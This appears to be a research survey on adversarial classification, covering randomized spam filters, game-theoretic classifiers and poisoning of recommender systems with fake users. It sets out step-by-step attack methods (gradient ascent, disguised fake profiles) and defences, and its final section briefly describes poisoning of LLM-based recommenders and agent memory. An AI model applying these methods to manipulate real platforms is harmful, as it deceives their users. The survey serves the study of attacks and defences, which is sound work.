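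In a harder test, the model started from an original email and ran on its own. Its average scores were 29.94 without noise and 20.75 with noise, close to the human averages. It matched the effect of the scoring rule less well. Without noise, the equivalence-based cost raised the model's scores by only about 10%, compared with 25% for people. Nobody tested the model on a new group of subjects in this experiment, and none of the subjects were professional spammers.

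### Why noise helped when the theory advised against it

According to the theory, a filter should be fixed against indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, and randomized against targeted ones. In the experiment, noise clearly hindered people who were disguising spam. This conflicts with the theory less than it seems to, because each subject tried to get a single email past a particular filter, which is much closer to a targeted attack.

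The theory also leaves out how noise slows an attacker's learning, which is the main thing the experiment measured. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker has unlimited verdicts to learn from. Against a filter that flips 10% of its verdicts, such an attacker would still recover the underlying rule, and a good disguise would then get through 90% of the time. The subjects had 20 attempts and didn't know about the noise. The noise slowed their learning, but the experiment doesn't show how long that effect would last against someone who sends thousands of test emails.

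Neither the theorem on targeted attacks nor the subjects' scores account for the filter's mistakes on legitimate mail. Flipping 10% of verdicts is the same as using a filter 90% of the time and its opposite 10% of the time. These two filters disagree on every email, so D = 1, and under the theorem the best mix would use each half the time. That mix would decide each email by coin toss and block half of all legitimate mail.

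In the experiment, flipping verdicts lowered the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail from 91% to about 83% (0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.828). The noisy filter caught 5 percentage points more of the rewritten spam but misclassified 8 points more of everything else. If all errors matter equally, flipping is worthwhile only when more than about 62% of incoming mail resembles the subjects' submissions. A false alarm usually does more harm than a missed spam email, which raises that threshold. Ke and colleagues advised designers to add a little noise but acknowledged the need to balance it against the loss of accuracy. Judging by their figures, flipping verdicts uniformly seems a poor way to add noise.

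### Games that charge for false alarms

Other researchers included false alarms in the defender's payoff and still concluded that the defender should randomize. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý and colleagues considered a detector with an adjustable threshold. A rational attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, so the researchers proposed drawing it at random.

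Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any classifier, whereas Vorobeychik and Li had compared two given ones. At equilibrium, the defender randomizes among rules that flag an input when it would be valuable enough to an attacker, and the attacker imitates normal behaviour within the most profitable range. In Vorobeychik and Li's simplest indiscriminate model, the damage f is the same however the filter randomizes, so randomizing has no deterrent effect. In the 2016 model, the attacker weighs the reward against the risk of detection, and the defender can change that risk.

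The defender often doesn't know what the attacker wants. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, modelled this with several types of attacker and a defender who knows only how likely each type is. Suppose an attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if input v goes undetected and loses Lᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. To keep that attacker's expected gain at or below Gᵢ, the defender must flag v with probability at least

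(Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v))

The best policy uses the smallest probability that satisfies this for every type, and never flags an input that no type would gain enough from. For example, if an attack gains the attacker 10 when undetected and loses the attacker 5 when caught, flagging it 40% of the time limits the expected gain to 4. The defender then only has to choose one number Gᵢ for each type, trading attackers' gains against false alarms. Unlike uniform flipping, this policy randomizes only where attacks would be profitable, so harmless mail that looks nothing like a profitable attack gets through.

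Experiments on spam also support randomization, though the attackers were simulated. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extended Brückner and Scheffer's games so that both sides choose at random. Its classifiers had a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than existing secure classifiers on spam and PDF malware, even against attacks they were not designed for.

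### Later theorems and defences

Later theorems seem to contradict one another. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, showed that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one can outperform it. Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic one outperforms it. Whether randomizing helps depends largely on which classifiers the defender may use. Heredia and colleagues also found conditions under which a random mix beats every classifier in the set it draws from, but the deterministic classifier that beats the mix may lie outside that set. A mix of simple filters can therefore help someone who can't find or train the more complicated deterministic one.

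Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared randomized and deterministic classifiers within a fixed family. The best randomized classifier can't be worse than the best deterministic one, because it can put all its probability on that one. They proved that it is strictly better if the best deterministic classifier still makes errors and there are two equally good ones that people can't game in the same way. Their proof assumes that whatever is best for the person gaming the system is worst for the learner. This assumption fits spammers better than loan applicants, because some applicants deserve the loan.

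Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, compared attackers who know a classifier with attackers who are still learning it, when the classifier can decline to answer a limited share of queries. Against an attacker who knows the classifier, the best policy is to decline queries near the boundary between the two classes, where the attacker wants confirmation. That policy is the worst one against an attacker who is still learning, because every refusal reveals that the boundary is close, whereas declining at random reveals nothing about the boundary.

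In the worst case, the number of queries needed to copy the classifier to within error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random refusals, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) with refusals near the boundary. The advantage of random refusals can vanish for linear classifiers when the data have a convenient distribution. Gaikwad's results concern refusals rather than false verdicts, but they support the same reading of the human experiment, that randomness unrelated to the boundary mostly hampers people who don't yet know where it is.

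How much randomness adds to a practical defence is less clear. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of features and used a random selection of them for each query. Attacks always succeeded against an ordinary SVM, but only 32.49% succeeded against the full method. Without random selection, 35.63% succeeded, so nearly all the protection came from other parts of the design. Random selection did more to slow attackers down, since the full method required more queries than the SVM in 78% of cases, compared with 65.5% without random selection. Accuracy on unaltered data was 96.5% either way, but the data were synthetic, with 600 examples and ten features.

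An attacker who suspects randomness can also send the same input again. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise a classifier's scores, warns that repeated queries expose a randomized version of its method. Ke and colleagues' filter would have the same weakness if it drew new noise for each submission. A spammer who sent an email five times and took the majority verdict would misjudge the filter's underlying verdict less than 1% of the time. Always giving identical emails the same verdict would block this trick, although a spammer could still try near-identical ones.

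## Poisoning recommender systems with fake users

A recommender system learns from its users, and anyone who can open an account can become one. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) worked out how a group of fake users should rate items to serve an attacker's goal. As in any poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the system trains on the data.

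### Filling in the ratings matrix

The data form a matrix M with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating Mᵢⱼ wherever user i has rated item j. Most entries are empty. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's missing ratings from the ratings of all users. Because the empty entries could hold anything, this requires an assumption, usually that a few underlying tastes explain most ratings, so that M is close to a matrix of low rank. Each user i has a short list of numbers uᵢ, each item j has a list vⱼ of the same length, and the predicted rating is uᵢᵀvⱼ. If the items are films, one number in vⱼ might reflect how much action the film contains, and the matching number in uᵢ would reflect how much the user likes action.

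Li and colleagues attacked two methods of finding such a matrix. Alternating minimization looks for the factors that minimize

Σ_rated (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢᵀvⱼ)² + λ(Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²)

where the penalty λ keeps the factors small. Solving for both sets of factors at once is hard, but solving for one set is easy if the other stays fixed, so the method alternates between them. It may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

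Nuclear norm minimization fills in the whole matrix directly. It penalizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. The penalty removes weak patterns, leaving a low-rank matrix. This method can reach the best overall solution but needs more computation.

### What the attacker can do and wants

If there are m real users, the attacker can add αm fake ones. Each fake user rates at most B items, and every rating must lie between −Λ and Λ. The attacker knows all the real ratings, the learning algorithm and its settings. Li and colleagues admitted that this much knowledge seems extreme, but they wanted to measure how vulnerable a recommender is in the worst case. They followed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, and noted that an insider could leak the details.

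The attacker may have several goals. Let M̄ be the predictions without the attack and M̂ the predictions with it. An availability attack tries to make the system useless by changing its predictions as much as possible:

R_av = Σ_unrated (M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ)²

An integrity attack raises or lowers the predicted ratings of a chosen set of items J, with a weight wⱼ for each:

R_in = Σᵢ Σ_{j in J} wⱼ M̂ᵢⱼ

A film studio could give its own film a positive weight and a rival's a negative one. A hybrid attack maximizes μ₁R_av + μ₂R_in. If μ₁ is negative, the attacker tries to shift the predicted ratings of the chosen items while changing other predictions as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

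### How a fake rating moves a prediction

To improve a fake rating, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it would affect the trained recommender. Retraining once for every possible change would take far too long. Li and colleagues instead used the learner's optimality conditions, the equations that hold when no small change in the factors can reduce the training loss. For item j in alternating minimization, the condition is

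λvⱼ = Σᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢᵀvⱼ)uᵢ

where the sum includes everyone who rated the item, real or fake. Because the equation must still hold after a fake rating changes, it shows how far vⱼ has to shift.

Take a single factor, with every user's factor fixed at 1 and λ = 0.5. If two real users rate an item 1, then 0.5v = 2(1 − v), so v = 0.8, which is also the predicted rating. A fake rating r changes the condition to

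0.5v = 2(1 − v) + (r − v), so v = (2 + r)/3.5

A fake rating of −2 lowers the prediction to 0, and one of +2 raises it to 1.14. Each extra point on the fake rating raises the prediction by 1/3.5, or about 0.29. With 200 real ratings instead of two, each extra point would raise it by only about 0.005, so it takes many more fake users to shift the prediction for an item with many ratings.

Holding the users' factors at 1 is an approximation. In a real system, a change in an item's factor also changes the factors of the people who rated it, and therefore the predictions for other items. Li and colleagues' formulas treat real users' factors as constant, so under them a fake rating of one film affects only the predictions for that film. In practice, a fake user's other ratings matter too, because they determine which real users the fake one resembles.

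The full attack, projected gradient ascent, works as follows:

1. Assign each fake user B items at random, with random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
3. Compute how each fake rating affects the attacker's goal.
4. Move each rating in the direction that helps, without going beyond ±Λ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ratings settle.

The attack on nuclear norm minimization has the same structure, but the nuclear norm penalty isn't smooth everywhere, so the derivation needs generalized optimality conditions and further approximations.

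Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, measured how much leaving out the indirect effects weakens an attack. They computed the exact effect of fake ratings by tracing it back through every step of training, which takes a lot of time and memory. To reduce both, they tried tracing back only the last 10% of the steps, and compared this with Li and colleagues' shortcut. Fake users created with the shortcut did much worse in most cases when tested on several other recommenders. The 2016 experiments may therefore understate what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

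### Making fake users look normal

Real people don't choose films at random, so fake users who do are easy to spot. Li and colleagues' second method starts from a model of normal behaviour, in which ratings of item j follow a bell curve with the mean ξⱼ and variance σⱼ² found among real users. It then draws a set of fake ratings M̃ with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢⱼ (M̃ᵢⱼ − ξⱼ)²/(2σⱼ²) + βR)

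where R is the attacker's goal. The first term favours ratings that look ordinary, and the second favours ratings that do damage. A small β gives better concealment and a large one more damage.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because R depends on the whole training procedure. Li and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves the ratings a little towards higher probability and adds random noise. The noise makes the result a sample from the distribution instead of its most probable point. Finally, they kept only the B ratings furthest from zero for each fake user.

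This model treats items as independent, so it captures how people rate each film on average, but not that someone who loves a film will probably like its sequel. The final step also keeps each fake user's most extreme ratings and drops the moderate ones. A detector that looked at combinations of films, or at how extreme the ratings were, might find the fake users quickly.

### Tests on film ratings

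Li and colleagues tested both methods on MovieLens, a public data set with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They shifted the ratings to run from −2 to 2. They used a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films for nuclear norm minimization. The baseline was a uniform attack, in which fake users gave random ratings to random films.

Gradient ascent changed the predictions most, the disguised version slightly less, and the uniform attack least. A t-test comparing the films that real and fake users had rated detected the gradient ascent users (p < 0.05), but did not detect the disguised users when β = 0.6 (p > 0.7).

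The attacks also changed the predicted ratings of individual films. An attacker who cared only about lowering one film's rating cut its average predicted rating from about 0.8 to about −0.3. An attacker who also tried to avoid attention by limiting side effects cut it only to about −0.1, a drop about a fifth smaller.

The measure of damage was how far the attack moved the predictions. Because this measure leaves out people's true ratings, a large value shows that the attacker has influence but doesn't directly show how much worse the recommendations became.

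The evidence for concealment is weak. The t-test compared only which films users rated, and a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which does not rule one out. Li and colleagues also chose β = 0.6 partly because the p-value had levelled off near 0.7 there, so the test result is not independent evidence that the fake users were well disguised.

Several of the six reviewers of *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* thought the assumption of full knowledge was too strong, and one wanted more than one data set. The reviewer who claimed the most expertise saw little difference in overall error between the optimized and uniform attacks until fake profiles reached 10% or even 15%. On the full data set, 10% would mean almost 14,000 fake accounts.

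The same reviewer called the uniform attack a straw man, because anyone trying to promote a film would at least have the fake users rate it. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that worst-case attacks are of interest in security, but added that the most powerful attacks are the ones that need the least. Another reviewer recommended rejection, partly because the paper offered no defence and didn't model the contest between attacker and defender.

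### Attackers who know less

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) credits Li and colleagues with pioneering gradient-based attacks on factorization-based recommenders and describes later attacks that work without access to the system's internals. PoisonRec finds effective fake profiles by trial and error, and CopyAttack copies the profiles of real users from another site. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), another method, RAPU, uses a statistical model to compensate for missing and noisy ratings.

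Tang and colleagues studied attackers who had the ratings but didn't know which recommender they were attacking. In a data set of visits to places, the attackers added 131 fake users, 1% of the number of real users, to promote sets of five venues. Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural recommender that the attackers hadn't used to design the fake users. For venues in the less visited half, the share of people who saw at least one of the five in their top 50 recommendations rose from 0.18% to 1.75%.

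Li and colleagues' attack did poorly when other researchers used it to promote items. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, explain that the attack aims to change predicted ratings, but people see only a short list of top recommendations. So an item's predicted rating can rise a lot without the item reaching anyone's list.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) included the gradient ascent attack in a comparison on a neural recommender. They used a smaller MovieLens collection with a million ratings and added 5% fake users, all of whom rated the target film. The table gives the share of real users who then saw a randomly chosen target film among their ten recommendations.

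| Attack | Attacker knows all ratings | Attacker knows 30% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Target plus random films | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Target plus some popular films | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Li and colleagues' gradient ascent | 0.60% | 0.40% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.99% | 0.92% |

Gradient ascent did worse than choosing the other films at random, and it lost a third of its hit rate when the attacker knew less. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues designed the method for a different kind of recommender and a different goal. On an even smaller MovieLens collection, gradient ascent did slightly better than random choice, with a hit rate of 0.90% compared with 0.78%. But when the fake users no longer had to rate the target film, its hit rate fell to 0.25%, the same as with no attack. Most of its effect therefore came from simply rating the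 target highly, as the reviewer's complaint about the baseline implied.

By 2025 the main practical question was how few fake users an attacker needed. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, pointed out that earlier attacks typically required fake users equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. With their method, an attacker first picks a trigger item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake users then rate or buy both the trigger and the target item, so the recommender learns to associate the two.

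On Amazon book data, adding ten fake users, equal to 0.1% of the users the attacker could see, put the target book in the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience, compared with zero for an earlier attack. That 1.14% is probably only 12 people, because all the rates that Mao and colleagues report for this data set are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests an audience of about 1,050. On MovieLens, a single fake user raised one recommender's hit rate from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two runs without any attack differed by more than that.

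The attack by Mao and colleagues still requires some data from the same platform or a similar one. They also say that using few accounts isn't enough to get an attacker past registration checks or fraud detection. Like the earlier researchers, they tested the attack on public data sets, not on a working platform.

### Detecting fake users and outvoting them

Li and colleagues ended by suggesting two defences they hadn't tried. One was to look for unusual correlations in the ratings, which their method of disguising fake users doesn't account for. The other was bagging, or training many models on random samples of the data and combining their predictions.

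Detection worked well against the undisguised gradient ascent attack. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on statistics such as how far a user's ratings depart from each film's average. It missed only 3% to 6% of that attack's fake users, and removing the ones it caught cut the attack's hit rate from 0.90% to 0.31%. It missed 23% to 38% of the fake users created by Huang and colleagues' own attack, and wrongly flagged about 13% of real users. In each case the classifier was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, which a real platform might not have. Huang and colleagues didn't test Li's disguised version.

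Tang and colleagues found that their fake users blended in with real ones in the factors of the recommender used to design them, but stood out in the factors of a different one. A platform could therefore use a second model that the attacker hasn't prepared for to look for suspicious groups of users.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, used bagging to provably limit the effect of fake users. They train many recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommend the items that get the most votes. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none of them, so the fake users cannot change the votes from those samples. Jia and colleagues use the vote counts to calculate how many of a person's N recommendations are guaranteed to remain under any attack by a given number of fake users. Without an attack, the system was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender, although most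 of the tests required training 100,000 small recommenders.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. In the standard setup for the million-rating MovieLens data, each recommender trains on a sample of 500 of the 6,040 users and casts one vote per person. Adding 30 fake users, about 0.5% of the real number, puts at least one of them in about 92% of the samples, and Jia and colleagues' formula then gives a guarantee of zero for a list of ten items. Smaller samples would tolerate more fake users but make the recommendations less accurate.

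The proof also concerns attacks that degrade recommendations in general, like Li's availability attack. Jia and colleagues left for future work attacks that promote a particular item. A guarantee that seven of ten recommendations will remain does not rule out such an attack, because the promoted item could take one of the other three places.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders use language models that read item descriptions and reviews, so attackers can falsify more than ratings. *VirusCascade* (2026) describes three stages in research on attacking recommenders. Attackers first injected false ratings, then made small changes to descriptions, reviews or prompts, and most recently corrupted the memory that a recommender agent keeps between decisions. In an attack called AgentSA, language-model agents write the fake profiles and reviews. *VirusCascade* itself concerns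 systems in which several agents reflect on their decisions together, so contamination in one can spread to the others.

*The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on language-model agents that use a recommender. The attacker poisons their recommendations in several stages. These recommendations keep changing as the agents respond to them, whereas Li's attacker faced a fixed set of ratings.

Researchers also continue to study data poisoning. *AlignPoison* (2026) applies it to recommenders that generate suggestions piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and *VENOMREC* (2026) applies it to recommenders that combine text with other kinds of data. Recent papers also revisit what an attacker can realistically know. *Spattack* (2025) criticizes many earlier attacks for requiring the complete rating history, which is often scattered or private, and *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks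 against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) considers attackers who can't see the instructions given to the language model.
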